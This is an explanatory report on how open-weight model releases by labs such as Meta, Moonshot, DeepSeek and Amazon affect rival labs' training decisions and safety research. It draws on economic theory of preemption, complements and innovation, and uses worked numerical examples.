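# How a leading lab's open release changes rival labs' research and safety investment

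## What counts as an open release, and who makes them?

An open release is an AI developer's publication of something that other developers can use and build on. Most often it is a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that are set during training and used to run the model. Some developers also release the training data and code, and some publish a technical specification without a model. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and many others have made open releases since 2023. After each release, rival labs that are training competing models, or had planned to, have to decide whether to continue. Releases also affect AI safety researchers, many of whom can only study the internals of models they can download. Whether open releases leave the field with more or fewer ways of making AI safe is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what the developer releases.

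### What a rival receives

Developers train a language model in two stages and then serve it, which means running it on computers that answer users' requests. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights over vast amounts of text until the model predicts text well. In post-training, which is cheaper, developers adapt the model to particular tasks and to rules of behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. A company with a closed model, such as Anthropic with Claude, keeps control of training and serving. It does not release the weights, and customers reach the model through an app or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests.

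An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the data and code are public. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, is an example. A rival that downloads K3 gets the results of pre-training and post-training without paying for either, and can serve the model as it is or post-train it further on its own data. Rivals can also learn from the technical report on K3's design and training, which Moonshot published with the weights, and from three pieces of infrastructure software that it opened (凤凰网科技, *Kimi K3正式开源*, 2026).

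*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Kimi with Meta's, Alibaba's and DeepSeek's model families as released with weights only, without their training data. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay therefore warns in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) that organisations should be careful with models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

Open licences vary in how much they restrict use. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and OpenAI's gpt-oss uses the Apache 2.0 licence, both of which let anyone use, change and sell the model. K3 has a custom licence that requires a company selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once the company's revenue passes $20 million. This term affects the firms most likely to compete with Moonshot. Lambert notes that many such licence terms have not been tested in court.

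A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. One example is Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. Its users can trace a behaviour back to the documents it may have come from, or remove some of those documents and run the training again, which people who have only K3's weights cannot do. Few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Some developers fall in between, such as Nvidia, which publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

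An open protocol is a published specification that any firm may implement to connect its AI systems to tools or to other systems. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, sets out how an AI application requests data or an action, such as a search of a company's files, from an outside program. A rival that adopts it avoids writing a separate connection for every tool but accepts a competitor's design. The rival doesn't receive a model or save anything on training costs.

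### Leading labs and their releases

In this report, a leading lab is a developer whose release becomes the default that others compare with or build on. It need not be the largest firm or own the most capable model. This definition is useful because adoption is uneven across the dozens of open models. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes a market with far more makers of open models than of closed ones, in which adoption is "brutally concentrated". Mozilla's figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many different models, suggest who leads. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there, by volume of text, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The figures cover only OpenRouter traffic, and its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so the figures may overstate the share of open models elsewhere.

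Meta and Alibaba fit the usual picture of a leading lab, a very large company whose other businesses pay for the research, but neither has released all its models openly. Alibaba has kept some Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max, behind an API. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from its open Llama models. Four months later Meta released a set of small open models, and Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that it planned to open Muse Spark 1.2 too. Those weights came out in October.

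DeepSeek and Moonshot are smaller than Meta, but their releases came to play the same role as Meta's. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Moonshot is a start-up that had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about eleven times higher. An explanation of open releases that applies only to large companies with money to spare will therefore miss half of the cases.

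Five releases mark the main line:

- **February 2023, LLaMA (Meta).** Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week unauthorised copies were circulating online.
- **January 2025, R1 (DeepSeek).** R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It drew wide attention to Chinese open-weight models.
- **August 2025, gpt-oss (OpenAI).** A lab known for closed models joined in, but kept its best model back. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which scores 150 on Epoch AI's capability index against 141 for the larger gpt-oss model.
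- **July 2026, Kimi K3 (Moonshot).** With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model to date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* conceded that it trailed the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **December 2026, Ergo (Amazon).** Amazon (2026) presented Ergo as first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reported.

The lead among open models changes quickly. Meta announced its model in October 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, and Ergo overtook the model less than seven weeks later.

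### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best open and best closed models matters to a rival because it shows how good a model has to be before anyone will pay for it instead of using a free one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best closed model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it identified the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average of three months.

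The four-month gap comes from a rule that favors open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs. When Epoch instead required the open model's score itself to be higher, the gap was six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on a different index from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka also gives the lag on the day each model's weights came out, which was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. The lag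 is smallest on release day, because it then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

The estimate of three to six months for general ability probably understates how far open models are behind. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them harder towards the public ones. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Amazon's launch figures for Ergo show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat every closed model in the comparison. On a private coding test that Amazon had built from its own work, it scored 58.6, while the three current closed models scored between 78.7 and 85.3. Amazon was promoting a competing model, but the comparison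 between Kimi and the closed models did nothing to help Ergo. Public indexes also exclude the models that closed labs have not released.

For safety, the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability may matter more than the gap in general ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and found it four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported a gap of six to seven months for the successor, GLM-5.3. The two teams used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap widened again over the summer.

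### Competitors and users

Competing labs and researchers want different things from a release. Competing labs have to weigh the model against something they sell or were about to build, so they care most about its capability and licence. Researchers use the model as a research tool, so they care whether it fits on the machines they have, whether they can see how its developer made it, and whether colleagues use the same one, which makes results comparable.

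The releases that alarm rivals are often not the ones that researchers rely on. Lambert's list of the key open-weight models for research contains LLaMA, its successors up to Llama 3.1, and three generations of Alibaba's Qwen. It omits R1, gpt-oss and K3, although all three appear on his general timeline of important releases. Size is probably part of the reason. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, needs two top-end desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, and K3 has more than three times as many parameters. According to Mozilla, the best open model that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 index points below the best open model overall.

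Some organisations belong to both groups. Ai2 trains its own Olmo models, but it also built Tülu 3, a published post-training recipe, on top of Meta's Llama 3.1. Still, a release can affect the two groups in opposite ways, so evidence about one cannot stand in for evidence about the other. For example, a release could persuade a few companies to stop pretraining while giving hundreds of academics their first capable model to study.

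### What consolidation and diversification would look like

Meta describes its open releases as "part of how safety work advances across the field". Testing a claim like that requires defining what counts as a safety approach. Here it means a distinct method for making a model safe or showing that it is safe, such as training it on written principles, filtering dangerous material out of its training data, reading its internal activity, or screening its outputs. Safety approaches consolidate when more of the field depends on fewer of them, and diversify when that dependence spreads across more of them.

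A simple measure from economics gives the effective number of approaches among labs. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, where each share is the fraction of labs that rely mainly on one approach. If five labs each use a different approach, the effective number is five. If three of them drop their own work and adopt a released model with the safeguards its developer built in, the shares become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the squares add up to 0.44, and the effective number falls to about 2.3.

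The count can differ between stages of making a model. Everyone who builds on K3 inherits Moonshot's choices about what to include in its pretraining data, but each can still do their own post-training and output screening. If the three labs in the example all build on K3 but add their own safeguards, the field has consolidated in pretraining and stayed as varied as before in the later stages. Counting models would miss this, because a hundred adapted versions of one release would count as a hundred models even though they share the same pretraining. It also matters whether an approach is used in a product. Ten new methods in academic papers diversify research, but they do not diversify the protection of users until a lab adopts them.

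Even if such a count shows labs growing more alike, open releases may not be the cause. Staff may move between labs, or a law may require the same tests of all of them, so the count should be compared with what the labs would have done without the release. Variety also differs from safety investment, which is the staff, computing power and money a lab devotes to safety and the delay it accepts for it. A field could increase that investment every year while putting all of it into one method.

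## Why do leading labs give models away?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives its competitors something that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train. It may do this on principle, but it can also profit in several ways. When it should release the model, and under what licence, depends on how it hopes to profit, so rivals can get some idea from a lab's motives of whether its next model will be free too.

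### What a lab can gain

Economists most often explain corporate open source through complements, which are products that become more valuable when another product gets cheaper. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) traces this explanation through software research going back to 2002. Suppose a task costs a company $6 in model fees and $4 in computing. If the model becomes free, the bill drops from $10 to $4, and every company that values the task at between $4 and $10 becomes a new customer for computing. Firms that sell chips or rent out servers therefore gain from free models, whoever makes them. Meta earns its money from advertising in its apps, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut the company's revenue (Fortune, 2025). That argument has weakened since July 2026, when Meta began selling developers access to its Muse Spark models.

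A lab may also want its design to become the standard that others build for. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta had to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. If most developers write their tools for Llama, Meta can use those tools and no competitor can cut it off from them. Outsiders may also improve the model, for example by finding faster ways to run it, and the lab can use those improvements in its products.

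Releases also demonstrate technical skill, which helps a lab recruit researchers and attract investors. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert argues that Chinese labs must appear to be keeping up with the best closed models to raise money. But recruiting alone would not explain releasing the weights, because a lab can impress researchers with papers.

A lab that is behind can also use a free model to take revenue from the labs ahead of it. When Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below its competitors in July 2026, Zuckerberg said that other labs' prices carried "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Meta can cover its costs with advertising, while labs that depend on access fees cannot. Muse Spark 1.1 was a cheap closed model, so this is only indirect evidence about open weights. Free weights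 would put more pressure on the same margins because any hosting company could offer the model and undercut the leaders.

Finally, a lab that is short of computers can release its model's weights so that other companies can run the model for users. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Krywko that US export controls have limited Chinese labs' computing capacity since 2022, and that opening the weights lets them "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built.

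Reasoning from each motive gives these expectations:

| Motive | Likely timing | Likely licence |
|---|---|---|
| Making a complement cheap | Whenever the complement needs customers, even if good free models exist | Free for anyone who might buy the complement |
| Setting a standard | Early, before developers settle on something else, and then repeatedly | As permissive as possible, even for rivals |
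| Gaining outside improvements | While the lead over other free models is small | Permits modification |
| Recruiting and reputation | Soon after training, with a detailed technical report | Almost any |
| Denying revenue to a rival | As soon as the model can replace the rival's paid one | Free for commercial use, including hosting |
| Borrowing computing capacity | When demand exceeds the lab's own servers | Permits hosting, perhaps for a fee |

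K3's licence requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. This matches the last row, a lab that wants others to host its model and wants a share of their income. A lab trying mainly to set a standard or to hurt its rivals would have left that term out. Meta's licences vary with the model. Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on a laptop, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the software vendor Mixpeek. The much larger Muse Spark Open, which competes more directly with Meta's paid service, has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms".

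### How a lead affects the decision

Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, tested whether developers are less willing to open a model that is well ahead of the free alternatives. The data covered 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning marked out of 100. For each model, Habibi calculated the lead, meaning its score minus that of the best open model available at the time. The study then used a linear probability model, which treats the chance of release as a straight-line function of a model's characteristics:

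chance of release = α + β × lead + γ × other characteristics

In all four versions of the calculation, each 10 points of lead went with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of release (β between −0.010 and −0.011). For-profit developers were 14 to 18 points less likely to release a model than other developers. Big Tech firms (here only Google, Meta and Microsoft) were 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 39 points. In the version with both estimates, the two roughly offset each other, so the Big Tech firms were about as likely to release a model as non-profit developers with the same lead.

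The model's absolute score made almost no difference once the regression accounted for its lead. This fits a lab that cares about profit, since customers will not pay much for a model that is barely better than a free one. It also fits a lab that cares about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, since a model barely better than a free one adds little new danger. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

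The paper also shows only a correlation. OpenAI and Anthropic built businesses on paid access and raised large sums to stay ahead, so their business model could explain both their lead and their closed weights. MMLU scores exist for only some models, and Habibi notes that better models may be more likely to have one. Some developers contributed several models, so the data contain fewer than 86 independent decisions. The paper dates from January 2025, before most of the relevant releases.

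### Why the size of a firm matters

Habibi also built a theoretical model of the decision. A firm owns a share *m* of all the applications that could use a language model, such as search engines and office programs. Its language model has quality *q*, which is higher than the quality of the best free alternative. If the firm keeps its model closed, it can use the model in its own applications and sell access to everyone else. If it opens the model, it loses those sales, but other users start to improve it. The model's quality in the next period is then:

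- closed: *q* + *ψK*(own)
- open: *q* + *ψK*(own) + *φK*(others)

Here *K* is the computing power that the firm or others use to fit the model to their applications, and *ψ* and *φ* measure how effectively that computing power improves the model. Keeping the model closed has a further disadvantage, because outsiders who use the free alternative improve that model instead. A closed firm should therefore charge less than the price that would maximise its current income, so that it loses fewer customers to its competitor.

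Habibi proves that if a firm is indifferent between opening and closing a model at some quality level, it will open any model below that level and close any model above it. A bigger lead lets the firm charge higher access fees, so it has more to lose by opening.

The largest lead at which the firm still opens its model first rises and then falls as *m*, its share of applications, grows. A firm with few applications gains little from a better model in its own products, so it prefers to sell access. A firm with very many applications already improves the model so much through its own spending that outside help adds little. Habibi found this pattern by solving the theoretical model with illustrative numbers, so it does not show what share of applications makes a real firm most open.

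Patent data give a rough idea of what share of the possible uses real firms own. Habibi counted the technical categories in US patent applications involving text generation. Meta's applications covered 11% of them, Microsoft's 12%, Google's 13% and IBM's 25%. Even the largest technology companies may therefore own only a modest share, which would give them reason to want outside help. But a count of patent categories doesn't measure how many people use a product, and Meta's apps have far more users than IBM's software.

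If the model is right about leads, the firm furthest ahead will seldom release its best AI model openly. OpenAI's early history fits this prediction. It released GPT-2 openly but kept GPT-3 closed when GPT-3 was far ahead of any free model. The most influential open releases should instead come from strong followers, whose models are good enough for others to adopt but not good enough to command the highest prices.

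### Four labs

None of the five main releases from LLaMA to Ergo was the best model available at the time, so the broad pattern holds, although the individual cases fit it less neatly.

OpenAI's choice to open gpt-oss but keep GPT-5 closed fits the prediction about leads. It fits the inverted U less well, because OpenAI depends on selling access and should prefer to keep its models closed. But Habibi assumes a firm with only one model, while a real lab can give away a model that would have earned little and sell another.

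Moonshot is a clear example of a strong follower, but it is also a small company with few applications, so the inverted U predicts that it would keep K3 closed. Its shortage of computing power probably explains why it released K3 openly anyway. A lab that cannot serve all its customers gives up less by letting others serve them, and Chan notes that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access after other companies start hosting K3. Habibi's model does not include limits on computing power.

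Amazon is a useful test case because Habibi's data included none of its models. Amazon's Ergo scored 65.4 on the company's private coding tasks, ahead of the previous generation of closed models but well behind the current one. On a private test of very long tasks, it scored 20.5, compared with 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon could therefore hardly have charged as much as the strongest labs. Amazon says it released the weights because customers wanted to run models on their own hardware or customise them with their own data. Customers who use their own hardware pay Amazon nothing, but those who don't have enough hardware can rent servers from Amazon's cloud business.

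Meta was also a follower when it decided to open Muse Spark. The model trailed those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta marketed it as a cheaper alternative, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. But Muse Spark had also trailed its rivals on some tests in April, when Meta launched it as a closed model, so being behind does not by itself lead a lab to open its models.

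In Habibi's theory, everyone uses the best free model, so releasing a weaker one achieves nothing. But Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable *American* open-weight model. Releases like Meta's make sense if customers also care about price, speed or where a model comes from, which the theory leaves out.

### Who signed the open-weights letter

Companies' interests are also visible in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026 that urges the US government not to restrict open-weight models. It appeared a week after Moonshot unveiled K3 (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that there were 235 by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

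The longer list, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes many companies that sell complements:

- **Chips and servers:** Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo.
- **Cloud computing:** Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave and Nebius.
- **Hosting for open models:** Hugging Face, Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten.
- **Software that can run on any good model:** SAP, ServiceNow, Notion and Atlassian.

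Meta named seven companies that would sell access to Muse Spark Open from the first day, and six of them had signed, which shows how closely the interests match. Other signatories have less to sell, such as Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Lambert's Interconnects also signed, which is relevant when weighing his views on open models.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend although they offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Google sells cloud computing, which is a complement to open models, but OpenAI's reasons are less obvious. Days earlier its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". But the letter does not commit anyone to release a model, so OpenAI gave up little by signing.

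Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Habibi's theory offers a commercial explanation. A firm with a small lead benefits when outsiders are good at improving open models, while a firm with a large lead earns more when they are not, and so has a reason to lobby for restrictions. *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* (Revell, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never advocated a ban and disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Safety concerns and commercial interest could both have kept Anthropic from signing, but Habibi's theory would also have predicted that OpenAI and Google, which signed, would decline.

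### Openness as a principle

A company that profits from openness may still be right about its benefits. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that open weights let many more people find faults and develop safeguards. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. Zuckerberg also makes a political argument. In an August 2026 essay, quoted in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026), he rejected the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power".

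As part of his 2024 case for openness, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and companies with more computing power can keep less powerful bad actors in check. This argument holds only if those with the most computing power are the ones who should prevail. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, replied in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would use models like Llama to hold on to power.

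The best evidence that principle matters comes from developers with no other product to promote. The non-profit Ai2 gives away far more with its fully open Olmo models than a company would need to in order to win cloud customers. When a company's principles and profits both favor open release, its motives are easier to judge from what it does once the two conflict.

### Opening first and closing later

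Developers who build on a free model risk its maker keeping the next one closed. A lab can't take back weights already downloaded, but they become outdated as other models improve. OpenAI was an early case, releasing the weights of GPT-2 but not GPT-3. Alibaba has since kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed, and Meta is the most fully documented case.

Meta allowed only non-commercial use of the first LLaMA, then released Llama 2 under a more permissive licence in July 2023. A year later Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a good future with AI, but by July 2025 he was warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Meta had just reorganised its AI work, after critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated Llama 4's training data. It had also spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI. When Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed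 model in April 2026, many developers who had built on Llama were worried, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*.

Zuckerberg promised at the launch that the Muse family would include open models, and Meta kept that promise. On 10 August, Meta announced that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). It released them 71 days after launching version 1.2. By then it had also released Muse Spark 1.3 and the stronger Muse Wonder, so it was not giving away its best model.

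Meta returned to openness two weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights. That timing fits Habibi's theory, because a strong free competitor reduces what a lab can earn by staying closed. It also fits other explanations. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors, and Zuckerberg presented the decision as a response to Chinese open models. Meta's policy changed twice in about a year, while its stated belief in openness stayed much the same.

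A lab might also stop releasing models because it runs out of money. Lambert wrote in mid-2026 that nobody yet knew which business strategies could support open models. He expected Chinese labs to have trouble raising funds first, possibly before the end of the year, and the effects to appear in their models three to nine months later. In early December, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

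## When does a free model stop a rival from training its own?

A free model preempts a rival lab when it makes training a similar model unprofitable before the rival has trained one. The rival must therefore estimate whether customers would still pay enough to cover the cost of training. Economists have studied preemption since the early 1980s, mostly in patent races. Their reasoning applies only partly to free AI models, because a patent keeps competitors from using a technology, while a release gives it to them.

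### Preemption by patent

In a classic 1982 argument, the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed why a monopolist might race to patent a substitute for its own product. Suppose the monopolist earns $100 million a year. If a newcomer patents the substitute and enters the market, competition lowers prices and each firm earns $40 million. The patent is then worth $40 million a year to the newcomer but $60 million to the monopolist, whose profit would otherwise fall from $100 million to $40 million. The monopolist will therefore outbid the newcomer, as it will in any market where one monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together. It may never use the patent, because it bought it to keep the newcomer out.

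Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes firms cannot transfer patent rights. If they can, a newcomer that wins the race can sell the patent to the monopolist, who then has less reason to get there first. The argument also leaves out luck. As *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out, even an arbitrarily small advantage lets the leader preempt its rival in a race without chance. When nobody knows who will succeed or when, the monopolist may invest less than the newcomer, because an early success would replace profits that it already earns. Kenneth Arrow made this point about existing profits decades ago, in a passage that opens Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation: Did Arrow Hit the Bull's Eye?*

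A preemptive patent protects the profits that pay for it, whereas a free release lowers what every lab, including the one that released it, can charge for a model of that quality. Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist would therefore have no reason to give its product away unless it earned money from something else, such as advertising or cloud servers. A patent also blocks every product it covers, however good, but a rival can still sell a better model than the free one, and can even build on the free one to make it.

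### Preemption by publication

Firms sometimes give inventions away to limit their competitors. In defensive publishing, a firm publishes an invention so that nobody can patent it (Henkel and Pangerl, 2008, *Defensive Publishing*). The firm gives up its own right to exclude others (Johnson, 2014, *Defensive publishing by a leading firm*). *Defensive Disclosure of Patentable Inventions under Antitrust Enforcement* (2014) found that IBM disclosed more inventions defensively when antitrust enforcement was stronger and when legal settlements limited its patents. That suggests firms give more away when it becomes harder to exclude others.

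In *Publish or Perish*, Parchomovsky (2000) gives an example of how publication can hurt a rival. Firm A designs a computer chip that is 10% faster than the best one available, which would normally be enough for a patent. Firm B's design is only 5% faster, which is too little for a patent. If B publishes its design, patent examiners must compare A's chip with B's, and A's improvement may then be too small to qualify.

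A free AI model has a similar effect through prices. Customers compare a rival's model with the best free one, so the rival can charge only for what its model does better. But firm A loses only its exclusive right to the faster chip, which it can still sell, while a lab with a closed model keeps exclusive control of its weights and loses most of what it could charge for their use.

A leader may also persuade a rival to give up by publishing, which shows that the leader is committed. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, analyses a race in which the leader has finished its research and can disclose the results before the firms pay for development. After a disclosure, the follower knows it will face a competitor, but it can also use the results.

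Suppose research results score between 0 and 1, development costs 0.5, and each firm keeps 80% of its product's value if both succeed. Under Gill's formulas, a follower that expects to be alone will always continue, but one that expects a competitor will continue only if its results score at least 0.25. Suppose the follower scored 0.1 and the leader 0.6. If disclosure closes a fifth of the gap, the follower's score rises to 0.2 and it quits, whereas closing half the gap raises the score to 0.35 and the follower continues.

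Gill finds that leaders with very good results tend to keep them secret when disclosure would help the follower a lot. Disclosure doesn't deter the follower when development is cheap, because the follower will continue regardless. Under strong competition, disclosure may be unnecessary because the follower already assumes that the leader will continue. Releasing a model's weights helps rivals about as much as any disclosure can, so it is a poor way to signal commitment. A lab that wanted only to discourage rivals could announce a strong model and publish nothing. If releasing weights stops rivals from training their own models, it is likely to do so mainly through its effect on prices.

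### A worked training decision

Suppose a rival lab could spend $50 million to train a model worth $80 to each of 1 million customers over one year. For simplicity, suppose also that running the model costs nothing and that the lab has no other competitors. It can charge each customer $80, take in $80 million and make a $30 million profit.

Now a leading lab releases a free model worth $60 to the same customers. Someone who can get $60 of value for nothing will pay at most $20 for a model worth $80. The rival's revenue would fall to $20 million, so it would lose $30 million by training its own model. But the rival could post-train the free model instead. If it spends $5 million to raise the model's value from $60 to $75, it can charge $15 and earn $10 million.

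| Choice | Value to each customer | Highest price | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, with no free model | $80 | $80 | $80m | $50m | $30m |
| Train, with a free model worth $60 | $80 | $20 | $20m | $50m | −$30m |
| Post-train the free model | $75 | $15 | $15m | $5m | $10m |
| Train a much better model | $120 | $60 | $60m | $50m | $10m |

The last row is for a stronger lab that can reach $120 for the same $50 million. It still makes a profit, because customers will pay $60 for the improvement over the free model. In general, training covers its cost if:

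number of customers × (value of own model − value of free model) > training cost

A rival profits from training its own model only if its extra value to each customer, compared with the free model, multiplied by the number of customers, exceeds the cost of training. If training costs $50 million, there are 1 million customers, and the free model is worth $60 to each of them, the rival's model must be worth more than $110 to each customer. Without the free model, it would only need to be worth more than $50.

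A release can end a lab's pretraining even when pretraining would still make money, because post-training the free model may earn more. A lab whose own model would be worth $115 would earn $5 million by training it and $10 million by post-training the free one. Training earns more only if the lab's own model would be worth more than $120. A lab that switches to post-training stays in business but no longer trains general models of its own.

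The $10 million from post-training depends on little competition. Other labs can post-train the same free model, and if two of them reach $75, each will undercut the other until the price is close to zero. Both would then lose most of the $5 million they had spent.

Customers also differ in how much more they value a rival's model than the free one. A lab with 200,000 specialist customers who each value its model $300 more can take in $60 million, enough to cover a $50 million training cost. A rival may also find buyers among customers who distrust the free model's origin or have no convenient way to run it, because the free model is worth less than $60 to them.

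A free release can only prevent spending that has not yet happened. A lab that has already trained its $80 million model will still sell it for $20 million, since that is better than nothing. A lab partway through training would earn $20 million by finishing or $10 million by switching to post-training the free model, so it should finish only if the remaining training costs less than $10 million.

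The same $10 million limit applies if the release makes training cheaper. K3's technical report and infrastructure software, for example, could help a rival train its own model. If they cut the cost of training the $80 model from $50 million to less than $10 million, the rival would do better to train it.

An expected release can also deter a lab. Suppose a rival plans to sell its model for a year but expects a free one to arrive after six months. It would earn $40 million in the first half of the year and $10 million in the second, just enough to cover the training cost. If it expects the release any earlier, it should not train the model. Free models have recently matched the best closed ones within about three to six months, so a lab planning a year of sales has to allow for one arriving during that year.

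### When a free model pushes a lab to move ahead

A free model might instead spur a lab to build something better. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found strong evidence that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, in an inverted U. In the paper's theory, competition encourages firms that are level with each other to innovate, because moving ahead lets them escape it, but discourages firms that are behind. The data do not cover AI labs, so applying the result to open models is an inference from other industries.

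Whether a free model stops a rival from training its own depends on how the release changes the rival's gain from upgrading. Take a lab that has already trained its $80 model and could build one worth $120 for another $50 million. The table shows what it would earn from 1 million customers before paying for the upgrade.

| Situation | Keep the old model | Build the better model | Gain from upgrading |
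|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | $80m | $120m | $40m |
| Free model worth $60 | $20m | $60m | $40m |
| Free model worth $90 | $0 | $30m | $30m |
| Free model worth $60 that cannot do half the customers' new jobs | $20m | $90m | $70m |

Without a free model, upgrading would earn the lab an extra $40 million but cost $50 million, so the lab does not upgrade. A free model worth $60 greatly reduces the lab's profit but does not change this decision, because the lab loses $60 million whether or not it upgrades. A free model worth $90 is better than the lab's old model and lowers the gain from upgrading to $30 million, because the lab would lose $90 million with the upgraded model but only the $80 million it was earning with the old one.

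A release therefore strengthens a rival's incentive to upgrade only if it cuts the profit from keeping the current model by more than it cuts the profit from upgrading. Aghion and colleagues allow for this, writing that competition "may increase the incremental profit from innovating". A free competitor doesn't always strengthen the incentive, and under the simple pricing in the first three rows it never does, however good the free model is.

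The last row shows one way a release could lead the lab to upgrade. Suppose half the customers would use the better model only for jobs that the free model cannot do at all, such as very long programming tasks. They would still pay $120 for it, while the others would pay $60. The release then reduces the lab's profit by $60 million if it keeps its current model, but by only $30 million if it upgrades. The gain from upgrading rises to $70 million, so the lab upgrades, which it would not have done without the release.

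A rival is most likely to keep training its own models after a free release if it is near the frontier, where its next model could do things that no free model can. It might also continue if investors fund only labs that stay ahead, because it would lose funding as well as sales if it stopped. It is less likely to continue when customers mostly want a cheaper way to do what they already do.

A lab with no product yet makes no profit if it doesn't train a model, so a free release can only reduce what it would gain by training one. The same release could therefore lead an established lab to build a better model and a newcomer to give up. Aghion and colleagues predict a similar split across an industry, in which the average technological distance between leaders and followers grows as competition increases.

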